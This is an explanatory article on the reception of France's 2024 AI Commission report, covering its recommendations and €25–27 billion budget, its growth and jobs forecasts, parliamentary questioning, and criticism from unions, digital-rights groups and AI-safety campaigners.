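# How the press, industry and civil society received the 2024 report of France's AI Commission

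## What did France's AI Commission propose in March 2024?

On 13 March 2024, France's Artificial Intelligence (AI) Commission gave President Emmanuel Macron its report, *IA : notre ambition pour la France* ("AI: our ambition for France"). The government had appointed the commission's fifteen experts six months earlier. Its leaders were the economist Philippe Aghion and Anne Bouverot, who chaired the board of the École normale supérieure in Paris. The commission made 25 recommendations and asked for about €5 billion of public money a year for five years. Trade unions, employers, and campaigners worried about the dangers of advanced AI responded to the report over the following months, and much of what they disputed stems from a few sentences in its opening summary.

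The Commission began as a committee on generative AI, which produces text, images or computer code on request. Élisabeth Borne, then prime minister, promised it on 28 August 2023 at the Rencontre des Entrepreneurs de France, a gathering of business leaders, and installed it on 19 September. Her office explained the decision in a press release, Hôtel de Matignon's *La Première ministre, Élisabeth Borne, a installé le premier comité de l'intelligence* (2023), saying that AI had suddenly entered daily life, that it raised questions about ethics, productivity and work, and that a country that did not master the algorithms would lose part of its sovereignty. France had had a national AI strategy since 2018, when the mathematician and member of parliament Cédric Villani wrote the first report on the subject. Borne wanted concrete proposals within six months for adapting that strategy.

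The government asked the experts to "help put France at the forefront of the AI revolution", a phrase quoted in the French Artificial Intelligence Commission's *AI* (2024), the official English version of the report. It did not really ask them whether France should be in that race at all, so critics who wanted AI development to slow down were disagreeing with the government's request as much as with the report.

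### Members and method

Borne's office published the following list of members, with the posts they held in September 2023.

| Member | Post at the time |
|---|---|
| Philippe Aghion (co-chair) | Economist specialising in innovation |
| Anne Bouverot (co-chair) | Chair of the board, École normale supérieure |
| Gilles Babinet | President, Conseil national du numérique (national digital council) |
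| Joëlle Barral | Scientific director, Google |
| Alexandra Bensamoun | Law professor; member of the culture ministry's copyright advisory council |
| Nozha Boujemaa | Digital trust officer, Decathlon; co-chair of the OECD's AI expert group |
| Bernard Charlès | Chief executive, Dassault Systèmes |
| Luc Julia | Expert in generative AI |
| Yann LeCun | Vice-president and chief AI scientist, Meta |
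| Arthur Mensch | Founder, Mistral |
| Cédric O | Consultant; former secretary of state for digital affairs |
| Isabelle Ryl | Director, PRAIRIE (Paris AI research institute) |
| Franca Salis-Madinier | National secretary, CFDT Cadres |
| Martin Tisné | Co-founder, Open Government Partnership |
| Gaël Varoquaux | Computer science researcher |

Five of the fifteen members held posts in companies. Three of those companies, Google, Meta and the French start-up Mistral, develop large AI models, which later contributed to complaints about conflicts of interest. Salis-Madinier, the only trade unionist, handled digital policy at CFDT Cadres, the managers' and professionals' branch of the CFDT, one of France's largest union confederations.

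The French Artificial Intelligence Commission stated that its members served in a personal capacity and worked independently of government and parliament, so formally none of them spoke for an employer or a union. They gave the text their "general approval", and the recommendations represent "a majority consensus". That wording allows for dissent on particular points but does not identify who dissented or on what. It also makes it less surprising that the CFDT, which had an officer on the Commission, criticised the report on the day it came out.

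The Commission worked from September 2023 to February 2024. Fifteen rapporteurs, who did much of the supporting research and drafting, joined the members for 23 plenary sessions. Bouverot later told parliament that these took place every Friday at the Collège de France. The Commission reported holding 600 hearings with experts and interested parties, including the CNIL, France's data protection authority, whose own powers were under discussion. Another 200 people or organisations contacted it unprompted, and about 7,000 people contributed to a public consultation on Agora, a mobile application. These figures show how widely the Commission consulted more than whose advice prevailed, since the fifteen members decided the recommendations.

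### The case for spending, and six lines of action

The Commission based its plan on the argument that AI will make economies more productive, but that the main gains will go to countries that master the technology, and France is not yet one of them. Investment in AI in the United States was twenty times the French figure, and still three or four times as high after allowing for the size of the two economies. A single American company held 80% of the world market for designing the graphics processors on which generative AI runs. During the previous digital wave, between 2001 and 2022, wealth per head grew by 29% in the United States and by 14% in France. The Commission attributed this gap largely to France's weaker command of digital technology.

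The Commission used imperial China to illustrate what a country loses by abstaining from new technology. In the middle of the seventeenth century, Chinese output per head was only 10% to 20% below that of Britain or France. By 1900, after the dynasties had turned against foreign trade and new techniques, it was a tenth of theirs. The comparison is vivid but stretched, because China took no part in entire industrial revolutions, whereas the French government was deciding how much to spend on a technology that, as the Commission itself remarked, hardly any country could keep out.

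From this diagnosis the French Artificial Intelligence Commission drew six lines of action.

The Commission first proposed teaching AI in all higher education courses, including mixed degrees such as AI with biology or law, and providing lifelong training for people already at work. It also wanted continuing public debate in ordinary places, for which it coined the term "AI café". It included social dialogue under the same heading, the French term for consultation and bargaining between employers, unions and the state. Workers and their representatives would help decide how AI entered their workplaces.

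On finance, the members proposed steering French household savings towards innovation, for instance by changing the taxation of life insurance, a favourite French savings product. That would take years. In the short term, they asked for a €10 billion investment fund, "France & AI", to back AI companies and help older firms adopt the technology. Aghion told a parliamentary hearing two weeks after publication that €3 billion would be public capital and €7 billion private. He said the private share would have to come mainly from large companies because France lacks the pension funds that play this part in the United States.

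Training or running a large model requires computing power, meaning data centres and specialised chips. The Commission recommended a joint European order to secure supply, and public guarantees that new data centres would have customers. It also proposed simpler procedures for builders and help with connecting to the electricity grid. Developers would receive a tax credit for renting computing time at centres in France. In the longer term, the Commission wanted support for a European AI chip industry.

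On personal data, the commission proposed adding innovation to the CNIL's mandate, changing the make-up of its board and giving it more resources. It also wanted to end the requirement for the CNIL's prior approval for some uses of health data. On cultural data, it proposed a technical platform where AI developers could negotiate with the owners of French texts, images and recordings for the right to use them, and standards for disclosing what material a model was trained on.

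The Commission called for an "AI exception" in public research. AI researchers would face fewer administrative constraints, under the slogan "zero hindrance". They would also earn more and could more easily work part-time for companies. Public research resources for AI would double. Bouverot told parliament that the aim was to stop talent leaving, above all for large American firms whose pay and working conditions French laboratories could not match.

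The last line of action was world governance. The members proposed a World AI Organization. A coalition of like-minded countries would found it, and governments, companies, researchers, citizens and unions would all take part. It would share scientific findings and set binding standards for AI systems and for auditing them. The members also proposed an international fund of €500 million a year for AI in the public interest, and a "1% AI" mechanism under which anyone investing in computing power would commit 1% of it to developing countries.

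These six lines leave out a good deal. About a third of the proposed money was for AI in public administration, health care and schools. The Commission also favoured open AI systems, which outsiders can inspect and adapt, and pressed for tougher competition policy so that a handful of firms would not control the market. The co-chairs picked seven priorities from the 25 recommendations. Sorbonne University's AI centre, SCAI, reproduced the list without comment the next day in *Report proposed by the government's AI commission* (2024). The list follows the six lines closely but gives French culture its own entry.

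### "Reasoned optimism"

The first half of the report, headed "Dedemonizing AI, without idealizing it", answers questions that a worried citizen might ask. Critics attacked four of the answers, all of which also appear in the summary.

On the economy as a whole, the commission said: "We don't expect mass unemployment or an automatic acceleration of growth." But it estimated that, with the right policies, AI could double France's annual growth for about a decade.

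The commission expected some occupations to shrink or vanish and most others to change. "Despite the uncertainties", it believed that the effects at the national level would be "generally favorable to employment". It based this judgement partly on its own comparison of French firms with and without AI.

The French Artificial Intelligence Commission dismissed what it called horror scenarios and wrote that "today's AI systems will not lead to the end of humanity". It regarded AI that surpasses human intelligence in every task as hypothetical. In its view, this prospect called for vigilance and a capacity to test the most advanced systems, but should not dictate policy.

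As for the price, the members called the plan "realistic and affordable" because it would come to 0.3% of total public spending.

On 26 March 2024, Bouverot and Aghion appeared before parliament's office for evaluating scientific and technological choices (OPECST) and the Senate's foresight delegation. Bouverot twice described the Commission's approach as "optimisme raisonné", or reasoned optimism, according to the official record, OPECST's *Audition de Philippe Aghion et Anne Bouverot* (2024). Aghion similarly called the Commission's view of the economic and social effects "raisonnablement optimiste" when France's Economic, Social and Environmental Council (CESE), an advisory assembly of unions, employers and associations, invited him to speak about AI and work (CESE, 2025).

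The commission's members called their optimism "reasoned" because it came with conditions. Aghion told the parliamentarians that AI had great potential for growth and jobs, but that France would have to reform education, competition policy and the labour market to realise it. As a warning, he cited the American economy, where computers and the internet lifted growth in the late 1990s until, in his view, a few giant firms discouraged newcomers and stagnation followed. In their introduction, the members admitted that they could not predict the future and expected some of their proposals to prove wrong. At the hearing, Bouverot said she regretted that they had not dealt better with AI's environmental impact, and Aghion thought the subject probably deserved its own report.

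The good outcome that the Commission forecast depends on its reforms, so a reader who doubts they will happen has less reason to be optimistic, even if they accept all of the Commission's estimates. The co-chairs had no power to carry anything out, and they seem to have felt this weakness. They had asked for a new national strategy by the end of June 2024 and a review at least once a year. When a deputy asked who would steer the work, Bouverot turned the question back to the parliamentarians and wondered aloud whether the Commission might itself follow progress every six months.

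### The first reactions, by date

The longest critique came from Pause IA, a French campaign group, in the form of a 96-page counter-report. The Centre pour la Sécurité de l'IA (CeSIA), an organisation that works on AI safety, the study of how advanced AI could cause serious harm and how to prevent it, also published a note on the report. Around them stand these dated responses:

- **13 March 2024.** Luc Mathieu, national secretary of the CFDT, responds on the day of the handover. Mathieu (2024), in *Commission de l'IA*, welcomes the recommendations on training and social dialogue but finds the report "excessivement optimiste" about jobs.
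- **26 March 2024, morning.** The employers' federation Medef discusses the report at its digital conference, where the size of the proposed investment attracts notice. Senator Christine Lavarde mentions this when she opens the parliamentary hearing that evening.
- **26 March 2024, evening.** Deputies and senators question Aghion and Bouverot for an hour and a half. Some ask whether €25 billion over five years is enough to compete with the American giants, others about patients' data, artists, rural areas and low-skilled workers.
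- **14 January 2025.** The Economic, Social and Environmental Council adopts an opinion on AI in the public interest, and the group from the CGT, another of France's largest union confederations, abstains. In its declaration the CGT (2025) complains that the opinion mainly served to lend civic backing to the AI Action Summit, the international meeting that France was to host in Paris on 10 and 11 February, and traces the summit's inspiration to the "rapport Aghion". Instead of a new World AI Organization, it wants a stronger International Labour Organization and an international standard on AI at work.

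## How did the press and business react, and was the price credible?

Journalists mostly repeated the AI Commission's figures without examining them, and they did not all repeat the same ones. Some put the cost at €5 billion a year for five years, others at €27 billion in total, and one news site gave the impression that it was much higher. There is little record of how business organisations reacted. Members of parliament asked harder questions about the money, some of which can now be answered by looking at what the government later spent.

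### Coverage in France and abroad

On the day of the handover, the French daily Le Monde ran a headline with "at the cutting edge" in quotation marks. INSEAD, a business school where Aghion teaches, lists the article in English as Le Monde's *AI action plan* (2024), with Aghion's name beside the headline. The newspaper was reporting somebody's confidence in France rather than judging the plan.

Two months later, Gilles Babinet argued in a column in the business daily Les Echos that France should bet on AI in the service of ecology. The column later appeared in an exam paper for senior local officials, CNFPT's *3ème concours d'administrateur territorial* (2025). It is not an outside opinion, because Babinet had sat on the Commission, which had also recommended making France "an AI pioneer for the planet".

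Foreign editors picked the angle that suited their readers. Research Professional News, which covers research policy, led on the "AI exception" in public research. Its reporter pointed out that this would mean rewriting civil service rules, and put the cost of the whole plan at €27 billion. Later that month, the outlet's *Government’s third major AI announcement in weeks includes funding for fundamental mathematics* mentioned the €27 billion alongside a new AI research programme with a budget of €73 million until the end of 2030. The Commission's request was about 370 times that budget, though the outlet drew no conclusion from the contrast.

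Brussels Signal put the annual cost in its headline, *French AI push ‘will cost €5 billion a year,’ report finds*. The article is largely a summary, but it misstates the funding. Brussels Signal reported that France was to set aside €10 billion immediately for the France & AI fund and "a further €5 billion" every year, so a reader could easily conclude that the state would pay €35 billion. But companies were to supply €7 billion of the fund, and the public share falls within the €3.6 billion the Commission had already budgeted for investment in companies.

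Brussels Signal was more critical about Mistral. It objected to French lobbying because France had won concessions for the company in the negotiations over the European Union's AI Act by arguing that French AI had to stay independent, and Mistral had then signed a deal with Microsoft. The site did not mention that Mistral's founder had been a member of France's AI Commission.

By late May, the occasion for coverage had become Microsoft's announcement of a €4 billion investment in French data centres and AI. The German broadcaster DW's *France is reaching for the stars in artificial intelligence* (2024) quoted Aghion as saying that AI could add 0.8% a year to French GDP for ten years if the government adopted a proper industrial policy and invested "at least €25 billion". Noah Greene of the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, doubted that Europe would use its potential,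 citing France's complicated labour code, investors' habit of putting their money in the United States, and the EU's ambition to lead in regulation. Véronique Ventos, co-founder of the Paris start-up NukkAI, said that labour law had never held her company back, but advised against taking on Google in fields such as data storage. Both were discussing French and European prospects in general, and DW did not report what either thought of the Commission's plan.

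The OECD, an organisation of mostly rich democracies, took no position. Its *Progress in Implementing the European Union Coordinated Plan on Artificial Intelligence* noted that the recommendations were still under examination. Campus France, the public agency that promotes French higher education abroad, called the report "highly interesting" in *Artificial intelligence*, but the agency is hardly independent of the government that commissioned the report.

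### What business organisations said

The only evidence of Medef's reaction is Senator Lavarde's remark at the OPECST hearing that the employers had noted the amount of investment. Lavarde mentioned neither an endorsement nor an objection. Employers had an interest in the amount, since the plan included €3.6 billion for investment in companies and another €2.6 billion to encourage firms to use AI, but that doesn't show they agreed with the Commission's view of AI.

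Neither France Digitale, which represents start-ups, nor Numeum, the trade body for software and IT services, is known to have issued a statement on the report. Some large companies were already close to the process because their executives sat on the Commission.

### Why €25 billion and €27 billion are both in print

The €25 billion and €27 billion figures both come from the Commission. The summary gives €5 billion a year, or €25 billion over five years. At the end of the report, the members priced each recommendation and gave a total of €27 billion, but the prices add up to €27.4 billion, or nearly €5.5 billion a year.

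| Recommendation | Cost over five years (€ million) |
|---|---|
| A European chip industry suited to AI | 7,700 |
| Digital technology and AI in public services | 5,500 |
| Investment in digital companies and business transformation | 3,600 |
| Health data and AI in care | 3,000 |
| Encouraging firms to use AI | 2,600 |
| The other twenty recommendations | 5,001 |
| Total | 27,401 |

Five recommendations account for more than four-fifths of the money, and four cost nothing, including the one on social dialogue. The English edition of the French Artificial Intelligence Commission's report also carelessly gives two consecutive recommendations the same description, about attracting talent. One costs €10 million and the other €1,025 million, so a reader cannot tell from the table what the larger sum would buy.

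The €2.4 billion gap between €25 billion and €27.4 billion is large by the standards of French AI policy. The OECD put the state's commitment to the main lines of its AI strategy at about €1 billion over 2022–2025.

Aghion and Bouverot preferred to compare the plan with past spending. They told parliament that France had invested about €3 billion of public money in AI over eight years, or €375 million a year. On that basis, the Commission wanted to multiply annual spending by thirteen or more. The comparison probably exaggerates the increase. Bouverot described the €3 billion as money spent on the strategy that followed Villani's 2018 report, whereas the new plan included general digital infrastructure for government departments, which a narrower count of AI spending would leave out. Even so, the request was very large. French taxpayers alone would have supplied the equivalent of a quarter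 of the EU's annual target for the decade, which the European Court of Auditors (2024) puts at €20 billion from public and private sources across all member states.

### The France & AI fund

The Commission proposed the fund as a quick remedy for a shortage of private capital. In 2022, venture capitalists, who finance young and risky companies, invested $2.8 billion in AI in France and $56.8 billion in the United States. Adjusting for the size of the two economies, the Commission calculated that France needed between $5.6 billion and $7.2 billion more each year, and called for investment to at least triple. A more ambitious target would be $15 billion a year.

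The €10 billion was to be in place by the end of 2024, perhaps in two stages. Part would go into other investment funds, part directly into companies alongside private investors, and part into loans for firms that were modernising. To show that the private share of €7 billion was within reach, the members divided it among the 250 largest French-controlled companies and arrived at about €25 million each. That adds up to €6.25 billion. To reach €7 billion, each company would have to pay €28 million, and none was obliged to take part.

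Even a full fund would have covered the annual shortfall for less than two years. The members seem to have understood this, because they also wanted lasting reforms. They estimated that redirecting 0.1% to 0.3% of household savings, which stood at just over €6,000 billion, would be enough. That €6 billion to €18 billion would come from changes to life insurance and supplementary pensions that only parliament and the government could make.

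### The forecast of €250 to €420 billion

The Commission's most striking number was its estimate that AI could make French GDP €250 billion to €420 billion higher in 2034. The estimate covers the effect of AI as a whole, and the calculation does not include the Commission's €27 billion plan. It therefore doesn't show that the plan would return at least nine times its cost every year, as comparing the two figures might suggest.

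The members cited studies of individual workplaces, including one in which customer service staff with an AI assistant became 25% more productive. They took the size of the national gain from history instead. If AI did as much for productivity as electricity did in Europe in the 1920s, they reasoned, growth would rise by 1.3 percentage points a year. If it did as much as digital technology did in the United States around 2000, the rise would be 0.8 points. They expected growth of 1.35% a year without AI. The extra GDP after ten years is then

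Y × [(1 + 0.0135 + a)¹⁰ − (1 + 0.0135)¹⁰]

where Y is GDP at the start and a is the boost from AI. With Y at €2.7 trillion, roughly the size of the French economy at the time, a boost of 0.8 points gives about €250 billion and a boost of 1.3 points about €420 billion.

This formula has no term for public spending, so its result would be the same if the plan's budget were halved or doubled. It compares a France that adopts AI with one that does not, although the Commission's members thought it virtually impossible to keep AI out. Estimating the return on the plan would require comparing adoption with and without the plan, and the Commission offered no such comparison alongside its forecast.

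There is still a reasonable argument for connecting the gain to the plan. The lower estimate is modelled on an American boom from which France had benefited little. If French companies adopted AI as slowly as earlier digital tools, the country might not reach even 0.8 points, and training or investment could help it get there. This is presumably what Aghion meant when he told DW that the gain depended on industrial policy and €25 billion. The plan would not need to account for much of the gain to be worthwhile. A tenth of the lower estimate would be €25 billion in 2034 alone, although the state would recover only part of that in tax. The plan could well have paid for itself, but the Commission did not show that it would.

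The forecast is also less firm than the summary suggests. The claim that growth "could double" fits only the comparison with electricity, since a gain of 0.8 points would raise growth by about 60%. In another passage, the commission's members cite a gain of €500 billion "presented above", but the earlier figure is €420 billion at most. They did, however, say clearly that the boost would end once the whole economy had adopted AI. They thought AI might also raise growth permanently by speeding up innovation, but chose not to estimate this effect.

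### Doubts in parliament

At the hearing on 26 March, Lavarde asked whether the public finances could bear the cost. Aghion answered that total public spending would rise by more than €200 billion over five years anyway, so the government could find €5 billion a year without cuts by choosing which spending should grow faster. He borrowed a distinction between recurring expenses and investment in growth from Mario Draghi, the former president of the European Central Bank, and argued that investment in AI would later help France repay its debt.

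The distinction is sensible, but the reply assumes that much of the €200 billion was still available after pensions, health care and interest payments. The promise about the debt also depends on a link between the plan and growth, which the forecast leaves out.

Senator David Ros pointed out that the government had just announced cuts to research and higher education, the kind of spending that Aghion called an investment. Ros had asked the government whether finance ministry officials had used AI to measure the long-term effect of those cuts, and had received no answer. Neither co-chair addressed the cuts in their replies. Bouverot confirmed only that France was behind the United States in public and private investment.

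The deputy Alexandre Sabatou asked whether €25 billion could do much against the American giants, when OpenAI alone was worth more than €100 billion. Aghion replied that public money was meant to attract private money, as it had when France built its railways and when American agencies funded defence and medical research. He also repeated the report's warning about countries that stay out of technological revolutions. He gave reasons to invest, but did not show whether €25 billion was enough.

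Sabatou then pointed out that Nvidia, the leading designer of AI chips, had spent €7.4 billion on research and development in 2023, and that Europe made only 6% of the world's semiconductors. The Commission's largest single item was €7.7 billion for European chips, spread over five years. Aghion had already told the senators that Europe should position itself for the next generations of chips, and he did not return to the subject. The Commission had given a better answer in its report. It advised against using public money to compete on existing technology, because the money would not be enough without customers or an alliance with a digital giant. It wanted to support chips for running finished models and for building AI into everyday devices, where the market was still open.

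### What France has spent since

In November 2025, France's national audit office, the Cour des comptes (2025), reviewed French AI policy and divided it into three phases. The first, from 2018, strengthened research. The second got going in 2023 and aimed to spread AI through the economy. Macron announced the third at the AI Action Summit in February 2025, more than seven months after the Commission's end-of-June 2024 deadline for a new strategy. The auditors found that the first phase had dealt with only some of the issues identified in 2018. The subtitle of their report, *La stratégie nationale pour l'intelligence artificielle* (2025), recommends consolidating the policy's successes and widening its scope, which suggests that their overall view was fairly favourable.

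The €109 billion announced around the summit was private investment, a point that came up when deputies questioned the minister for AI a month later, in Assemblée nationale's *Audition, ouverte à la presse, de Mme Clara Chappaz* (2025). Bpifrance, the public investment bank, had its own €10 billion plan for AI. The proposed France & AI fund was the same size, but large companies were to put up 70% of its capital.

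Public spending has stayed far below what the Commission wanted. In a 2026 report the Sénat put the cost of the French AI strategy at €2.4 billion, less than half of what the Commission had requested for a single year. That is also less than the €3 billion that Aghion and Bouverot said France had already invested by early 2024, so the senators and the co-chairs cannot have been counting the same things. According to franceinfo's *La France va investir 655 millions d'euros supplémentaires* (2026), Prime Minister Sébastien Lecornu announced another €655 million on 16 June 2026, along with an AI chatbot for a million public employees. The money would have paid for about seven weeks of the Commission's plan, and the chatbot is close to its wish to bring AI into public administration.

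Private investment did not rise sharply at once either. The Comité interministériel de l'Intelligence artificielle's *Faire de France une puissance de l'IA* (2025) reports that French AI start-ups raised €1.9 billion in 2024. The prime minister's foreword to the Gouvernement français' *Plan national « Osez l'IA »* (2025) puts investment in French AI that year at €2.7 billion. Even the higher figure is about the 2022 level, which the Commission had wanted to triple, although one year was very little time for that.

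Calls for public money have continued since the Commission proposed its budget. In September 2026 the Conseil d'analyse économique, a group of economists who advise the prime minister, called for "ambitious" public policies to help generative AI spread through the economy, according to Boursorama's *IA et productivité* (2026).

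## What did unions, digital-rights groups and creators object to?

The unions and associations that criticised the AI Commission were more concerned with who would benefit and who would bear the risks than with the size of its budget. They disagreed with it about jobs, health data and the environment. Few published a full reply, and much of what they said later was about government policy, not the Commission's report.

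### The CFDT and the CGT

The CFDT approved of much of the plan. In *Faire des travailleurs les acteurs de transformations numériques justes et responsables* ("Making workers the agents of fair and responsible digital change"), Mathieu (2024) backed social dialogue, training, spending on the evaluation of algorithms and more openness about AI's environmental effects. The union even favoured massive investment in public services, provided that the state negotiated the changes with its staff and planned for the skills it would need.

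Critics who found the report too optimistic about jobs also complained that it offered no answer to people in occupations that AI could automate. This is a little unfair, since the Commission had recommended lifelong training. But training doesn't replace a lost salary, and the CFDT wanted a "job-transition insurance" for workers exposed to digital or ecological change. Mathieu did not explain who would pay for it or what it would cover. The union also wanted the €25 billion of public money to be conditional on respect for the general interest, and it wanted companies to discuss with workers' representatives how to share the gains from AI.

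The CGT, which had no officer on the Commission, was more critical. In its January 2025 declaration at the Economic, Social and Environmental Council, it said its abstention was not neutral and recalled a strong call for a moratorium on AI during the council's work. It complained that the tax administration had introduced AI without any social dialogue and that working conditions there had got worse. The CFDT wanted the government to keep the promise of social dialogue, but the CGT thought the state was already breaking it in its own offices.

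The CGT set out its demands in a contribution to the AI Action Summit of February 2025. The contribution covers AI policy in general and does not go through the Commission's recommendations. The CGT wanted union representatives to be able to veto an employer's AI strategy and the settings of the tools staff use. It called for a European directive and an international labour standard. It also wanted public money for companies' AI to depend on a prior independent assessment and on social and environmental conditions. The union objected to leaving the strategy to large technology companies and to subsidised start-ups which, in its view, exist to be bought by them. This objection applies to the Commission's plan because the France & AI fund would have put public capital into AI companies, though the CGT did not mention the fund.

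A veto goes well beyond social dialogue, since an employer can usually go ahead after consulting the staff, even if they object. The deputy Danielle Simonnet said in April 2026 that many companies presented AI as a marginal change to avoid even consulting their works councils, according to the Assemblée nationale's record of a hearing on AI and employment, *Effets structurels prévisibles de l'intelligence artificielle sur le marché de l'emploi* (2026).

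No original statement on the report by UGICT-CGT, the CGT's body for managers and engineers, seems to be publicly available.

### Was the Commission too optimistic about jobs?

The Commission's confidence rested partly on its own study of French firms, which Aghion described to OPECST in March 2024. The Commission used a large sample from INSEE, the national statistics institute, and looked back over three or four years. It found that firms that had adopted AI had created more jobs than they had cut. Aghion's view was that AI made these firms more productive and therefore more competitive, and that they hired more people as they grew than they replaced with AI. But firms that used AI for administration or marketing seemed to have reduced employment in those departments.

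These firms were using an older kind of AI. ChatGPT appeared only in late 2022, and the economist Simon Bunel, who carries out such studies himself, told the deputies in April 2026 that the available results concerned systems from before 2021. He said such studies always lag behind the technology, and that researchers also have to separate the effects of AI from those of the Covid crisis. Axelle Arquié, an economist at the research centre CEPII, said the difference matters because today's systems handle language and complex reasoning, and so threaten office workers whom earlier automation had largely spared. AI agents can also take over a whole process instead of a single task. The Commission may therefore have been right about the firms it studied but learned little about what generative AI would do.

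Comparing firms that adopted AI with firms that did not can also be misleading. Laure Baquero, head of forecasting at Unédic, which manages French unemployment insurance, told the same hearing that the companies quickest to take up AI were already the most productive. Some of them would probably have grown faster anyway, and it is hard for researchers to correct for this fully.

Even a reliable result for individual firms would not show how AI affects employment across the country. Suppose two competitors employ 100 people each. One adopts AI, takes customers from the other and grows to 110 employees, while the other shrinks to 85. The adopter has created ten jobs, but the two firms together have lost five. Bunel acknowledged part of this difficulty when a deputy predicted that a notary's office with ten clerks would soon need only one. He replied that gains in market share are real in manufacturing,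 but not necessarily in purely domestic markets such as notaries' services. He also warned that French firms that failed to adopt AI would lose out to competitors that did, so the worst outcome for employment might come from moving too slowly. That is a good reason to adopt AI, but it doesn't show that total employment will rise.

The French Artificial Intelligence Commission also cited two studies of how much work AI could replace, which gave estimates of 5.1% and 30%. Pause IA argued in its counter-report that the Commission's favourable conclusion went further than this evidence allowed. That seems right, because a sixfold difference between the estimates is a reason to be unsure of the national effect. But neither figure supports a forecast of mass unemployment, because studies of this kind measure how many tasks a machine could perform and leave out the jobs that firms may create when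 their costs fall and demand grows.

More research has not narrowed the range of estimates much. Bunel said published estimates ranged from 5% to 60% of jobs in developed economies. Baquero gave three reasons for the spread: economists made different assumptions in 2023 and 2024 about what generative AI could do, they classified occupations differently, and some tried to account for what society or the law would let a machine decide.

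Readers can easily mistake these estimates for forecasts of job losses. *IA et travail* (2026), by the business school think tank SKEMA Publika, opens with a study by the credit insurer Coface and the Observatoire des emplois menacés et émergents, which Arquié co-founded. It gives the study's result as nearly 5 million French jobs under threat by the end of the decade. Frédéric Valletoux, who chaired the April hearing, had pointed out that the observatory's study was about tasks that machines could perform and did not predict the loss of 5 million jobs.

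The economists gave the CFDT more support on how to help the affected workers. Arquié said that some job losses were certain and that the transition would be costly even if new jobs eventually replaced them. She said that lost factory jobs had not turned into data science jobs during deindustrialisation, and she did not think a policy centred on training would be enough this time. Baquero added that new jobs might require different skills, appear in other regions or come years too late. Arquié noted that in the meantime the state would collect less tax on high salaries and pay more in unemployment benefit.

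Bunel recommended the Danish model, in which the state encourages companies to adopt new technology but makes them help pay for their employees to move to other work. Aghion had praised the same model before parliament in 2024, so he and the CFDT were closer on this than Mathieu's statement suggests, although the union wanted a specific entitlement and Aghion spoke of a well-organised labour market.

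The evidence available by April 2026 did not settle the argument. Arquié cited early, disputed data suggesting that young people would feel the effects first, and Baquero said that this was already visible in the United States. Simonnet gave French examples, including the media-monitoring company Onclusive, which had cut half its posts in France. Bunel replied that a company in difficulty can use AI as an excuse for cuts it would have made anyway. Baquero had not yet seen the expected productivity gains in companies, because few had introduced generative AI throughout their organisation. The Commission's expectation that productivity would produce growth and that growth would produce jobs had barely been tested in France.

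### Health data and the CNIL

The Commission wanted to end prior authorisation for some uses of health data. It also wanted shorter response times, according to the regulatory database Digital Policy Alert. At present the CNIL can stop a project before anyone opens the patients' records. Under the Commission's approach, the people running the project would start on their own responsibility and the CNIL would check afterwards.

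Bouverot told OPECST that protecting health data remained extremely important and that the CNIL should keep its role in doing so. She said the CNIL, with its new task of supporting innovation, could advise companies early so that they could foresee legal difficulties. She feared that France would otherwise rely on medical tools developed mostly by others. Aghion argued that the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) already relied largely on checks after the fact, and that the CNIL's authorisations were out of step with it. He said France had excellent health data, researchers and doctors, and could be the best in the field.

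Senator Sonia de La Provôté thought the Commission treated protection as something that slows innovation. She believed it would do so less if the authorities dealt with patients' rights, doctors' liability and training in advance. Mathieu called privacy non-negotiable and wanted access to sensitive data allowed only within a strict, transparent and democratic framework. The CFDT did not say whether this framework required prior authorisation, so its position is compatible with later checks if they are strict enough.

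The main difficulty is whether they would be strict enough. A fine can punish a hospital or company that misuses medical records, but it cannot make the records secret again. Sanctions may also take years. Bastien Le Querrec, a lawyer at the digital-rights association La Quadrature du Net, gave deputies two examples in March 2026 (Assemblée nationale, *Table ronde, ouverte à la presse, réunissant des associations*, 2026). A court in Luxembourg had just annulled a GDPR fine of more than €740 million against Amazon on procedural grounds, although it accepted that the company had broken the rules. His association had also filed a series of complaints in 2018 on behalf of 10,000 people, and those that went to the Irish authority had still produced no result.

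Le Querrec's examples weaken Aghion's argument from the GDPR, although they concern technology giants rather than hospitals or medical researchers. The CNIL could check a French laboratory without waiting for Ireland, and the Commission wanted to give it more staff and money. But if checks after the fact work badly where Europe already depends on them, that is a reason to strengthen them before giving up authorisation for medical records.

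The co-chairs gave less explanation for the proposed change to the CNIL's board, and neither told parliament why its membership was unsuitable. An authority that must promote innovation as well as privacy may hesitate to stop a promising project, and new board members could make it more hesitant, depending on who appointed them.

It is unclear how far French law has since moved toward the Commission's position. By March 2026, the associations were more worried about the "digital omnibus", a package of changes to EU digital law. Katia Roux of Amnesty International feared it would deprive people of control over their data, and Le Querrec wanted governments to enforce the GDPR instead of weakening it.

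The associations had also objected to where France stores its health data. Maryse Artiguelong of the Ligue des droits de l'homme, a human-rights association, recalled its 2023 legal challenge to Microsoft's hosting of the Health Data Hub, the national platform for health research. The challenge failed, but the authorities later decided to move the platform to French companies. The move should reduce the risk that a foreign government could access the data, but it does not settle who should approve research projects.

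### La Quadrature du Net

La Quadrature du Net does not seem to have published a detailed response to the Commission in 2024. It devoted one sentence to the report in *It's not AI, it's state-of-the-art exploitation*, an undated fundraising appeal probably from the end of that year. It grouped the report with Mario Draghi's report on the European economy and accused both of flooding multinationals and start-ups with "cash money" to keep Europe in the race with the United States and China.

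The accusation fits only part of the plan, since nearly a third of the budget was for public services and health care. That spending would probably not reassure La Quadrature du Net, which believes that AI in public services makes automation and austerity worse.

La Quadrature du Net also said that Europe could not catch up and that the race was "lost in advance". The Commission, by contrast, concluded from France's lag that the country had to invest more. But La Quadrature du Net would probably have opposed the plan even if it had expected France to win, because it associates AI with surveillance, the exploitation of the workers who label data, and more intense work for everyone else. Le Querrec told the deputies in 2026 that replacing American or Chinese capital with French capital would not be enough, because surveillance has the same effect on citizens whoever carries it out. That goes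 against the Commission's hope that French and European companies would give the country more control over its future.

La Quadrature du Net became more active on AI around the Paris summit of February 2025, when it started a coalition called Hiatus to resist the technology's spread. In *AI Action Summit*, the group attacked Macron for speeding up the use of AI in public services, data-centre construction and deregulation all at once. It pointed out that billions were going into AI just after parliament had passed what it called the most austere budget in twenty-five years. These criticisms were aimed at the government, but the Commission had recommended several of the same policies.

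### Authors, artists and their works

No authors' society or other rights-holders' group seems to have published a direct response to the report. In parliament, La Provôté spoke up for artists, telling OPECST that training AI in French would not be enough to protect French culture and that the government should also consider the risks to authors, the economy and democracy.

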